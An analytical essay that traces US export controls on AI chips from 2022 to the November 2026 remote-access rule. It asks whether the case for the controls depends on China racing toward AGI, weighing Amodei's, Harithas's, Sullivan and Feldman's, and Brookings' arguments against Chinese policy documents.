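# Does the case for AI chip export controls depend on China racing toward AGI?

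## What do the controls restrict, and what reasons have been given for them?

Since October 2022 the United States has required exporters to obtain a licence before they send China advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chips or the machines used to make them. The government has mostly presumed that it will refuse licences for the best chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces these controls and has changed them every year since, sometimes loosening one while tightening another. Officials have defended the controls by citing China's armed forces, its surveillance of its own citizens, the American lead in AI, and the commercial influence that comes with the chip trade.

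Some of these reasons seem to assume that China is racing toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning here AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. Racing means making AGI the first priority for national or company resources, in order to reach it before others do. A country can instead prioritize using existing AI in its industry, government and army. If China is mainly doing that, part of the case for the controls may no longer hold.

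### AI chips and the machines that make them

A chip, or semiconductor, is a sliver of silicon with billions of components that store, move and process data. A laptop's main processor handles a few tasks at a time, each very fast, while an AI chip does many thousands of simple multiplications and additions at once. This suits AI because a modern model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, and running the model consists almost entirely of multiplying those weights by numbers that represent the input. Nvidia's H100, H200 and Blackwell chips are the best-known examples of AI chips.

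Training, the process that builds a model, takes so much arithmetic that it needs many chips. Developers feed the model text, images or code and adjust its weights slightly after each batch. Outside estimates suggest that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took roughly 2 × 10²⁵ operations. One H100 working at 40 per cent of its peak speed would take about 1,600 years to do that many, so developers spread the work over thousands of chips in a data centre. The chips constantly exchange results, so fast memory and fast links between chips matter nearly as much as raw speed.

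Running a finished model for users, called inference, takes little computing power per question, but a hundred million questions require a lot. A country that only wants to apply AI therefore needs chips too, and a rule that blocks a shipment keeps those chips from being used either to train models or to run them.

Nvidia and its rival AMD design their chips in the United States but don't own factories to make them. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of them. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States supply the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside the processor. TSMC depends on a few equipment makers: ASML in the Netherlands, the only producer of the lithography machines that print the finest patterns; Tokyo Electron in Japan; and Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States. China has its own chip designers, above all Huawei, and its own leading manufacturer,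 SMIC, but SMIC lacks ASML's best machines.

Controls on chips reduce the computing power ("compute") that China can buy now, while controls on chipmaking equipment make it harder for China to produce its own chips later. Much of this hardware is made in Asia and Europe, but the US can still restrict its sale because the foreign direct product rule extends US export law to certain goods that foreign factories make with American technology.

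### How the rules measure a chip

BIS rates each chip by its total processing performance (TPP). As National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) sets out, the figure is twice the chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulate steps, times the bit length of the operation, with the rate in trillions per second. A multiply-accumulate step is one multiplication plus one addition, hence the doubling:

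TPP = 2 × trillions of multiply-accumulate steps per second × bit length

Nvidia advertises about 1,979 trillion operations per second for the H100 on 8-bit numbers. That figure already counts multiplication and addition separately, so the rating is 1,979 × 8, or 15,832. On 16-bit numbers the chip runs at half the speed, but each number has twice as many bits, so the rating is the same and a manufacturer can't lower it by quoting the 16-bit speed instead.

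The newest rule, of November 2026, requires a licence when the chips that a data centre makes available to restricted foreign companies have a combined rating above 12,000,000. An H100 is rated at 15,832, so the limit is just under 758 H100s, or about 95 servers of eight chips each. For Nvidia's newer chips, National Law Review puts the limit at 334 B200s or 223 B300s. On the assumptions used above, 758 H100s would take about two years to complete a training run the size of GPT-4's. A Chinese company that stays under the limit can serve a fair number of users or train small models, but it can't train a model near the frontier in a reasonable time.

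### The rules since 2022

The first rule, issued on 7 October 2022, controlled advanced chips, computers containing them, supercomputers and chipmaking equipment (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, 2023). It was a country-wide control, so exporters needed a licence for the chips it covered whether the buyer was military or civilian. An end-use control, by contrast, restricts a product only for certain purposes or users. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions of its chips with links slow enough to fall just outside the rule's thresholds.

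BIS closed that gap in October 2023 by dropping the test for link speed. It also extended the licence requirement beyond China to about 40 countries (Legal 500, *'AI Diffusion' 2.0*, 2026) and to any company in the world with a Chinese parent. At the same time, it added two Chinese chip developers and their subsidiaries, 13 organisations in total, to the Entity List, the register of foreign organisations that may not receive controlled goods without a licence (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*). Nvidia then designed another chip for China, the H20. It had a TPP of about 2,400, but its fast memory made it good at inference.

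In December 2024, BIS shifted its emphasis to production, adding controls on more chipmaking equipment and, for the first time, on high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data quickly enough to keep fast processors from sitting idle. The AI Diffusion Rule followed in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. It would have required licences for AI chips worldwide, with 18 favoured countries in a first tier and caps on chips for many others. It also placed the weights of the most advanced AI models under export control. In May 2025, days before most exporters had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

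In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China, which in practice ended sales, but it reversed the decision in July. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance below 21,000, on conditions that included a limit on volume. The change covers the H200, which is much more powerful than the H20, and AMD's MI325X, at 20,919, but not the B200, at about 36,000.

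On 31 May 2026 BIS issued guidance that the licence requirement applies to companies headquartered in China wherever they take delivery. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend To D:5 And Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) traces this point to the October 2023 rule. Those companies could still rent access to chips.

### The remote-access rule of November 2026

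Remote access, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes it, means using chips in another company's data centre without receiving them. BIS concluded in 2009, and repeated in 2014, that selling such computing time was not an export, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Chinese companies rented chips this way. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* (January 2025), the chip analyst Dylan Patel named ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, as a top customer of several American cloud companies, and said Malaysia had added around three gigawatts of data-centre capacity in a few years, much of it for Chinese users.

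The new rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Anyone who supplies advanced chips to a data centre outside the United States now needs a licence if they know that the centre gives more than 12,000,000 TPP of access to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo. National Law Review counts 22 countries on the embargo list, "Country Group D:5", including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. BIS counts linked data centres as one, so splitting the chips over several sites does not avoid the licence requirement. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) points out that the rule also covers a customer from an unrestricted country who trains models for a Chinese company. Centres that already served such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. BIS exempted systems that only recommend products or content.

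A BIS rule now also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the agency sees a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion. Recipients with American headquarters or parent companies are exempt if the supplier reports each month. Holland & Knight also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for preapproved buyers, but other law firms' summaries list only the five countries. The rule also makes it harder for Chinese designers to have advanced chips manufactured abroad, and it formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule.

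If the rule is meant to keep American computing power from Chinese developers, it has one large gap. It governs exports, so according to National Law Review, a Chinese company may still rent computing time on chips inside the United States. The rule's legal basis is also uncertain. BIS had earlier supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would give it power over cloud services, but Congress has not passed it. WilmerHale therefore questions whether BIS has the authority for everything in the rule. BIS now maintains that its 2023 wording, which covered exports "for an entity" in China, already applied to data centres whose main user was Chinese.

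### Legal texts and speeches

In September 2022, three weeks before the first rule, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, gave a speech that people still quote as the real explanation of the policy. He said the United States had once been content to stay a couple of generations ahead in sensitive technologies, but now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips and other basic technologies.

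In *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) explained the October 2022 rule as a protection against China's military modernisation. In the rule itself, BIS also argued that China was using AI to track its citizens without regard for human rights. BIS did not cite a lead over China as a goal in itself.

The BIS preambles and Sullivan's speech are both evidence of the reasons for the controls, though they were written under different constraints. BIS has to fit its preambles to the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which gives it its powers, and officials drafting for a possible lawsuit will emphasize national security in its most familiar form. A speaker has more freedom, including the freedom to exaggerate. Sullivan's speech came two months before ChatGPT and covered chips, biotechnology and clean energy, and the "lead" he described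 was not a lead toward AGI. A government can want to stay far ahead in a basic technology without believing that its rival is pursuing a particular goal.

Over the next two years, officials came to present the AI reason for the controls as part of the military one. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) described the chips in its October 2023 rules as critical for military advantage, and Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, said the aim was to limit China's access to chips that could fuel AI breakthroughs with military uses. Holland & Knight (2024) similarly summarise the purpose of the December 2024 rule as reducing American help for Chinese production of advanced chips, given their military applications. This aim goes well beyond denying particular goods to an army. BIS wrote in the rule's abstract that it intended to "impair the capability" to make such chips, and Raimondo spoke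 openly of hindering China from producing the technology at home.

Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* reports that BIS intended the AI Diffusion Rule to keep advanced AI from malicious actors and to give access to countries that accepted security conditions. The Trump administration dropped the rule but kept most of this approach. ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets* reports that Jeffery Kessler, the official in charge of BIS, promised to provide AI to "trusted foreign countries" while keeping it from adversaries. The guidance BIS issued at the same time still focused on weapons. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* describes its warning that training models for Chinese companies could support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence.

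The government's reasons for restricting the H20 differed from its reasons for later allowing sales to resume. In April 2025, Nvidia told investors that the government had cited the risk of the chips ending up in a Chinese supercomputer. When sales resumed in July, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick argued on television that the United States should sell China enough to keep its developers dependent on American technology.

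The January 2026 text is the first of these legal documents to give roughly Sullivan's reason, and BIS used it to relax a control. BIS opened the text with the need to maintain "technological superiority" and called the change necessary for the security benefits of US leadership in AI. The conditions follow the same logic, since BIS wanted to ensure that China's advanced computing capabilities "do not exceed" those of the United States. This reason alone doesn't settle much, because it can support both banning sales and allowing them. When President Trump announced the sales a month earlier, he talked about jobs, manufacturing and taxpayers.

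*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security's press release for the November 2026 rule, says the rule is meant to stop anyone from getting around the existing limits by renting chips. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, quotes a sentence from the rule's preamble in which BIS aims to undermine the ability of companies from countries of concern to use American chips "to train advanced SI models". That sentence treats the training itself as the harm and does not mention military use. Another sentence from the preamble, quoted by Holland & Knight, refers to threats to US national security and foreign policy in general. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House of Representatives' committee on China, said in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes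 Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that the rule would help protect "America's lead in the AI race".

BIS now uses "SI", for "super intelligence", where its earlier rules had "AI". It applies the term broadly, and even its definition of an exempt shopping recommender calls it an "SI tool". The new term is therefore weak evidence that a race to superhuman AI motivates the government. The sentence on training is better evidence, but it fits a military worry about advanced models equally well. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) interprets the whole series of controls since 2022 as an effort to limit Chinese companies' compute for frontier models with both military and civilian purposes.

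| Date | Rule | Measure | Reason in the rule or official notice | Reason given in public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | First chip and equipment rule | Licences for advanced chips, supercomputer goods and chipmaking equipment for China | Military modernisation; surveillance | Sullivan: "as large of a lead as possible" |
| October 2023 | Revised chip and equipment rules | Tighter thresholds; more countries; Chinese-owned companies anywhere | Military advantage | Raimondo: AI breakthroughs with military uses |
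| December 2024 | Equipment and memory rule | High-bandwidth memory and more equipment | China's production of advanced chips, with their military applications | Raimondo: hinder production inside China |
| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule (no enforcement from May 2025) | Worldwide licences, country tiers, control of model weights | Keep advanced AI from malicious actors; give access to countries with safeguards | Kessler, on dropping it: serve trusted countries, exclude adversaries |
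| April and July 2025 | H20 ban and reversal | Licence requirement, then renewed sales | Ban: risk of use in a Chinese supercomputer | Reversal, Lutnick: keep Chinese developers on American technology |
| January 2026 | H200 rule | Case-by-case review below 21,000 TPP | "Technological superiority"; US leadership in AI | Trump: jobs, manufacturing, taxpayers |
| May 2026 | Guidance | Licence requirement follows Chinese-owned companies worldwide | Clarification of the 2023 rule | – |
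| November 2026 | Remote-access rule | Licences for data centres above 12,000,000 TPP of restricted access; five new countries | Stop evasion by renting; hinder training of advanced models | Moolenaar: "America's lead in the AI race" |

The reasons given fall into four groups. The race reason is that the United States must reach the most advanced AI first, or at least stay ahead, and that compute decides who does. The military reason is that AI chips make the Chinese armed forces more dangerous. The human-rights reason is that the chips help the Chinese state watch and control people. The economic-leverage reason is that the United States gains from its hold over a technology everyone needs, whether by withholding it or by selling it. An official can hold all four at once, and most seem to have held at least two. But the reasons make different claims about what China is doing with its chips,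 so each has to be assessed separately to see whether it still holds if China is not racing toward AGI.

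## How does the argument from a race to AGI work?

The race reason is an argument with several steps, and the people who use it seldom state all of them. Written out, it has five premises:

1. AGI may come soon, within years rather than decades.
2. Compute limits who can build it.
3. A lead in AI is hard to close, so whoever builds AGI first stays ahead for long enough to matter.
4. China would use the compute it can get to reach AGI.
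5. The controls cut that compute substantially, and in time.

If all five premises hold, the controls make it more likely that the United States reaches AGI first and keeps its lead. Only premise 4 concerns China's aims. Premises 1 to 3 are about the technology and do not depend on what Chinese leaders want, and premise 5 is about smuggling, enforcement and how quickly Chinese chipmakers improve. But the argument depends on all five premises, so in this form it fails if China has no interest in AGI.

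It is less clear how much interest in AGI the argument requires. Premise 4 could mean that the Chinese government already puts AGI ahead of other uses of its resources, or only that some Chinese company, given enough chips, would train the most capable model it could, for profit or prestige. The weaker claim is easier to believe and probably sufficient, because the Chinese state could take control of AGI built by a company in China, whatever the state's earlier plans.

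### Who makes the argument

In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Dario Amodei argues that good AI still needs many expensive chips. He was replying to the many people who had concluded otherwise after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, because R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1 in reasoning. Amodei runs Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, so he competes with the developers that the controls hold back.

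Amodei started from the scaling laws, the observation that models improve steadily as developers spend more compute on training them. In his made-up example, a $1 million model solves 20 per cent of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40 per cent and a $100 million model 60 per cent. Better methods lower these prices, he guessed, by a factor of about four a year. Developers spend the savings on better models, because those are worth more. A company with $100 million can then train a model that would have cost $400 million a year earlier. A rival with ten times the chips gets the same improvement in efficiency, so it stays ahead. Amodei argued that DeepSeek fit this pattern. It reportedly had 50,000 chips worth about $1 billion, and V3, the model on which R1 was built, came close to American models seven to ten months older.

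Amodei expected that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would take millions of chips and tens of billions of dollars to build, and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. The Wall Street Journal's *Trump Can Keep America’s AI Advantage* (2025), an opinion article he wrote with Matt Pottinger a few weeks earlier, similarly forecast AI smarter than Nobel Prize winners by 2027. He argued that smugglers can hide a billion dollars' worth of chips, but hardly a hundred billion. If China got millions of chips anyway, it and the United States would both have such AI, and China might put more of its talent and money into military uses. If it didn't, only the United States and its allies would have such AI, at least for a time. Since AI can help to build better AI, Amodei thought there was "at least the possibility" that a temporary lead would become a lasting one.

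Premise 4 is missing from this chain. Amodei asked whether China could get the chips, then moved directly from China having the chips to China having the AI. He supplied the premise in a February 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, predicting that the two states would by default "race to build it as fast as they can". He inferred this from their long rivalry and the technology's economic and military value, and cited no Chinese plan or budget.

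*Securing the AGI Laurel*, by Barath Harithas of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, makes AGI even more central to the argument. Harithas treats the controls as half of a strategy. They limit China's compute while American industrial policy, the other half, expands America's, until the United States reaches AGI. He says strategic planners believe that the first country to reach AGI "will usher in the hundred-year dynasty". He doesn't defend this belief, so support for premise 3 has to come from elsewhere.

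Harithas's main contribution concerns premise 5. He argued that China needs only enough chips in one place for one company to keep up, because a single developer trains a model. He therefore thought national totals were the wrong measure, though he estimated that the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips at the end of 2025 and China about 4.6 million. He judged that China could already match the largest American cluster of the time, about 100,000 chips, and perhaps clusters of 300,000 to 500,000 later, by combining smuggled chips, chips weakened for the Chinese market and Huawei's own. He expected this approach to fail only when a frontier model needed millions of chips, around 2030.

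Anthropic has since revised its chief executive's argument. Its *2028* (2026) drops the idea of a finish line and objects to the word "race" because it suggests that one side could win for good. The company expects "transformative" AI by 2028 and hopes the United States will then lead by 12 to 24 months, compared with an estimated lead of at least several months in May 2026. It also treats adopting AI at home and selling it abroad as separate parts of the competition, and warns that China could make up for slightly weaker models by putting them to use faster. That warning doesn't depend on premise 4. Anthropic would still worry about a China that only applied AI, but because of its military, police and commercial uses rather than about who reaches AGI.

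### Does the timing work?

Premises 1 and 5 are in tension. If AGI needs only a few hundred thousand chips, China can probably get them despite the controls, by Harithas's estimate. If AGI is 15 years away, China may by then make enough good chips of its own. *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors*, from the International Center for Law & Economics, makes the second point, arguing that if AI progress is slow, the controls would cost American companies revenue, hasten China's self-sufficiency, and no longer restrain China when AGI came. Amodei concedes much of this. He told ChinaTalk that Chinese chipmakers would probably catch up over 10 to 15 years, but that he didn't care much because the contest would be decided in 2026 or 2027, or by 2030 at the latest.

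The race argument for the controls is therefore strongest if AGI comes late enough to need millions of chips but before China can make them. Figures cited by Anthropic suggest that such a period exists. They put Huawei's output, measured in total processing performance, at 4 per cent of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. But the gap in access is smaller than the gap in output, because China also has foreign chips. Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, estimates that the United States had about 75 per cent of the world's AI cluster performance in May 2025 and China had 15 per cent.

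Some of that access was through rented chips. Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI* reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that remote access supplied 24 per cent of China's AI compute before the rule of November 2026. Losing that share would be a modest setback by the standard of scaling arguments, which are about tenfold differences in compute. It could still do more harm than its size suggests, because Alibaba and ByteDance trained their flagship models on rented chips in Southeast Asia, according to press reports cited by Anthropic.

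Developers need more than compute. Chhabra (2025), testifying for Anthropic before a Senate committee, called chips and the tools to make them the "single most significant, controllable factor" in whether China closes the gap. The word "controllable" is important because talent and ideas may matter as much, but the US government has no comparable way to withhold them.

### Sullivan and Feldman's eight worlds

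Jake Sullivan returned to the subject of his 2022 speech in January 2026. He and Tal Feldman, a law student who had built AI systems for the US government, published an essay in *Foreign Affairs* that Kritik Bakis' *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reprints in full. They did not claim to know whether China was racing. They asked what Washington should do under each combination of answers to three questions:

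- Will AI progress lead to superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people and can improve itself, or will it level off for a long period?
- Is it easy or hard to catch up with a breakthrough?
- Is China racing to the frontier, or is it putting its resources into adoption and expecting to imitate later?

Two answers to each question make eight worlds. The table lists what they prescribe for export controls in each.

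| World | Superintelligence | Catching up | China | Export controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Yes | Hard | Racing | Tighten "to the limits of enforceability", at every layer of the supply chain and together with allies |
| Two | Yes | Hard | Not racing | No prescription |
| Three | Yes | Easy | Racing | Useless if China has its own compute; otherwise still useful for buying time |
| Four | Yes | Easy | Not racing | No prescription |
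| Five | No | Hard | Racing | Still valuable to slow China, but must not hinder sales of American AI abroad |
| Six | No | Hard | Not racing | No prescription |
| Seven | No | Easy | Racing | Less benefit; in extreme cases they could harm the spread of American AI |
| Eight | No | Easy | Not racing | No prescription |

Four pairs of Sullivan and Feldman's worlds differ only in whether China races (One and Two, Three and Four, Five and Six, Seven and Eight). In every pair, they discuss export controls when China is racing and leave them out when it isn't. This is unlikely to be an accident, and it suggests that they see the controls mainly as a response to a racing China. It doesn't show that they would lift the controls if China weren't racing, because they don't advise against them in those worlds.

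The effect of catching up is easier to see. In World One, the prescription is the tightest possible controls, while in World Three controls buy some time at best. Controls remain valuable in World Five, but in World Seven they offer little and might backfire. The other two pairs, Worlds Two and Four and Worlds Six and Eight, have no prescriptions to compare.

We can roughly score World One at 3, World Five at 2, World Three at 1 and World Seven at 0. Making it easy to catch up lowers the score by two points each time, while removing superintelligence lowers it by one. So if China is racing, the ease of catching up matters more than whether superintelligence is possible.

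Whether ease of catching up matters more than China's aims depends on the score for a world without a prescription. If that score is zero, a China that stops racing lowers the score by 3, 1, 2 and 0 points in the four pairs, or 1.5 on average. Easier catching up lowers it by only 1 on average, because it makes no difference between two worlds that both score zero. If existing policy instead continues when China isn't racing, China's aims make no difference, and easier catching up lowers the score by two points in every pair.

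The text supports the second assumption in the worlds where catching up is hard. In World Two, Sullivan and Feldman want the United States to protect "model weights, compute, and key talent", and in World Six they would keep critical parts of the AI system at home. Neither phrase has to mean export controls, but it would be odd to guard compute this carefully while selling it freely to China. They also note that loosening the controls can make catching up easier. If a government in World Two dropped them because China wasn't racing, it could end up in World Four, where others can follow quickly once they try. There is little to protect in World Eight, though, because everyone can copy and China isn't trying to get ahead. These passages suggest that the ease of catching up matters more than whether China is racing, but this is an inference from Sullivan and Feldman's related recommendations.

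The evidence on how hard it is to catch up is mixed. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, published in December 2026, puts Chinese developers about six to seven months behind American ones, and estimates that they would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow the leaders' work. Followers can train a model on the outputs of a better one, which is called distillation, and can use methods that others have already tested at great cost. By this estimate, following cuts the gap by about half, which makes catching up much easier, but the remaining gap shows that copying still takes time.

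### The Brookings reply

Sullivan called President Trump's decision to allow H200 sales to China "nuts". Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (2026) uses Sullivan's own framework to challenge that view. It argues that the case for the toughest controls applies in World One. If superintelligence is only a few years away and only American chips can produce it, they could win the United States a permanent advantage. If superintelligence isn't imminent, they shut American suppliers out of the world's largest chip market and let Chinese chips take their place.

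This claim is conditional, so it can be right even if superintelligence is close. But the absence of superintelligence isn't enough to justify looser controls. World Five has no superintelligence either, and Sullivan and Feldman keep the controls there because China is racing and can't easily catch up. Brookings also has to show that catching up is easy or that China isn't trying. It offers some evidence that catching up is easy. It cites GLM-5, a model with coding abilities similar to those of American models, which the Chinese company Zhipu built entirely with domestic chips, and it notes that many industry analysts now see large language models as commodities. If catching up is easy, World Seven or Eight is the better comparison and the conclusion follows, but the argument would then depend less on the absence of superintelligence than the title suggests.

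Brookings also claims that progress had in fact levelled off by February 2026. It says scaling has "hit a wall", with modest gains on some benchmarks and no dramatic breakthrough, and it expects future progress to come from useful applications.

That claim was doubtful when Brookings published it and looks wrong now. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, with data to December 2025, found that the best score had risen about 90 per cent faster since April 2024 than before. Epoch's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives that OpenAI model a score of 167 in September 2026, up from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025. A month after the Brookings article, the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles that people can solve. Its launch paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), put the best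 model at 0.5 per cent. By September GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7 per cent under the foundation's standard conditions, according to its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

None of this shows that superintelligence is imminent. Models often improve very fast on a new test without improving as much at everything else, and the Epoch index rose in 2026 at about the same rate as it had since 2024. Anthropic described 2026 as the start of an acceleration, and Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, but the index so far supports this only weakly. The scores also don't show how much of the improvement came from more compute and how much from better methods, so a narrower version of the Brookings view, that adding compute alone brings less than it used to, could still be true. There is no longer a plateau,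 but someone who thinks that superintelligence is decades away can still accept the conditional claim.

### Denial as insurance

A supporter of the controls can drop the claim that China is racing and argue instead that it might start. Sullivan and Feldman expect China to "flip into racing mode overnight" if the United States reached superintelligence, and they warn in World Four that it could race in secret. Harithas suggests that a country could hide a large data centre in an aluminium smelter or an industrial park near a big dam, where nobody would notice the electricity use, and that Washington might not learn of a major advance until a year or two later.

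Insurance makes sense here because intentions can change faster than hardware. China could decide within a week to race, but without the chips it would need years to make or acquire them. A chip sold for harmless work can later be used to train a frontier model. Amodei told ChinaTalk that rented chips worried him less in the short run because the owner can cut off access at once, whereas a country that has the chips "can make model after model". He thought this applied even more to chipmaking machines. The insurance argument would therefore make chipmaking equipment the first priority for controls, chip sales the second and rentals a distant third.

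The reasoning can be written as a simple inequality. Denial is worth its price if

p × r × L > C

where p is the chance that China turns to racing while the chips are still useful, L is the loss if it reaches AGI as a result, r is the share of that loss that denial would prevent, and C is what denial costs in sales, influence and anything else. With p at 10 per cent and r at 20 per cent, L has to be more than 50 times C. People who think that AGI would decide the balance of power will find that easy to accept. People who expect AI to be an important but ordinary technology will not. So this variant replaces premise 4 with a much weaker claim and keeps the others, which now determine r and L.

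As insurance, the controls may lose their value before they are needed. If China starts racing in 2028, it will still lack the chips it couldn't buy in 2026. If it starts in 2038, the chips of 2026 will be obsolete, and ICLE fears that China will by then have built its own chip industry, partly because of the controls. Some critics also think the controls push China toward racing, which would raise p. And if L is very large, the argument would justify almost any restriction at almost any probability, including restrictions that nobody proposes, so its strength depends on the estimates of p and r.

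Defenders of the argument often add that the United States can lift a ban later but can't recall chips already sold. Sullivan and Feldman likewise advise governments to ask which policies they can reverse if the future turns out differently than expected. The point is fair for a single shipment but weaker for the policy as a whole, because Chinese customers who have moved to Huawei's chips and software may not come back when the ban ends.

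### A lead as room for caution

In the other variant of the argument, a lead matters because it gives American developers time to be careful. Amodei told ChinaTalk that with a two-year lead, "maybe we can spend six months" making sure that American systems were safe. If the two countries were evenly matched, neither could do this, since each would fear that the other would use any pause to get ahead. A country can widen its lead by speeding up, but that uses up the time it wanted for safety. Export controls widen the lead by slowing the rival down instead, so in his view they ease the conflict between winning and being careful. Even at the time, he said that the plan "may be futile".

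The argument requires only that China follow closely behind the United States, even if it isn't determined to build AGI, because American developers and politicians will still hesitate to slow down if they expect China to catch up. In World Two, where China isn't racing and can't easily catch up, Sullivan and Feldman think the United States could slow down on its own, and the controls would add little to its existing freedom to do so.

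Six months is a quarter of a two-year lead. A quarter of the six-to-seven-month lead that ChinaTalk estimates for December 2026 leaves less than two months of room. In September 2026 Amodei said he hoped for "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability (The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*), which is longer than the whole American lead. He therefore wanted coordination among companies, then among governments including China's, as well as restrictions on chips and chipmaking equipment. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that this combination was badly received in China. It is hard to ask a country for a joint slowdown while asking others to cut off its supplies, although Anthropic maintains that Beijing will be more willing to discuss safety when the American advantage is large.

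This calculation may be too pessimistic, because it assumes that Chinese developers would keep their pace if American ones slowed down. ChinaTalk argues that they would slow too, because they depend on learning from American models. Suppose this puts them six months ahead of where they would otherwise be. If American companies held each new model back for an extra six months, Chinese developers would lose about six months of new models to learn from, and the gap would stay roughly the same. If ChinaTalk is right, the United States could be more careful without a much larger lead. Chip controls would still help, because a shortage of compute would make it harder for Chinese developers to take the lead during an American pause, but they would matter less than if Chinese progress did not depend on American progress.

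Even a large lead improves safety only if someone uses the extra time for safety. American companies compete with one another as well as with China, so a company that pauses can lose ground to a domestic rival as well as a Chinese one. Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, reports that President Trump opposed slowing down, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins". A government that thinks this way will treat extra months as a reason to press on. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, argues that if AI becomes powerful enough to outweigh armies, industry and alliances, it isn't obvious that the country that built it will still control it, which is a problem for anyone who wants a lead for its own sake.

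Amodei proposes making the pause compulsory. In a second essay on pacing, he called for Congress to legislate a "speed limit" on AI systems that build their successors, and said that Anthropic already applied a 14-day version to itself (summarised in Parekh 2026, *AI*). A law would bind every American developer, which no single company's promise can do. Until such a law exists, export controls can give developers time for caution but can't make them use it.

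## Is China racing toward AGI?

The fourth premise of the race argument, that China would use its compute to reach AGI, treats China as a single actor. At least three groups matter here, and their aims can differ: the central leadership, local governments together with state research institutes, and companies. A company can pursue AGI even if the government cares mostly about factories, and a ministry can fund AGI research without prioritizing it over other goals.

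A racing government would prioritize AGI over other uses of AI in its plans and budget. It would direct the best chips to one or two developers and probably keep their results secret. A racing company would put most of its money and chips into ever larger training runs, even when it could earn more by selling what it already has. This is a demanding test, and the United States doesn't fully meet it either. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites the repeated loosening of the chip controls as a sign that the US government hasn't consistently acted as if it were in a race.

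### The central government

China's main AI policy is about adoption. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), usually called the AI Plus plan. The plan is to spread AI through six fields, including science, industry and public administration. The target for smart devices and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) is a penetration rate above 70 per cent by 2027. The later targets are above 90 per cent by 2030 and an "intelligent society" by 2035, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Initiative on AI hailed as growth catalyst* (2025).

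The percentages are less demanding than they look, because smart devices include phones and computers with AI features, which people replace every few years anyway. The AI Plus plan's omissions are more relevant to whether China is racing toward AGI. The plan doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence, as Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* points out. A follow-on policy for manufacturing, translated by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), does cover general-purpose models, but its goal is three to five of them for use in factories.

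AGI appears in China's 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030. The National People's Congress adopted the plan in March 2026, according to the defence publisher Janes. In DigiChina's specialist forum *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), the economist Martin Chorzempa counted 52 mentions of AI, compared with six in the 2021 plan. AGI gets one clause, at the end of a list of technologies that the state will encourage. Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) nevertheless calls the plan the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI.

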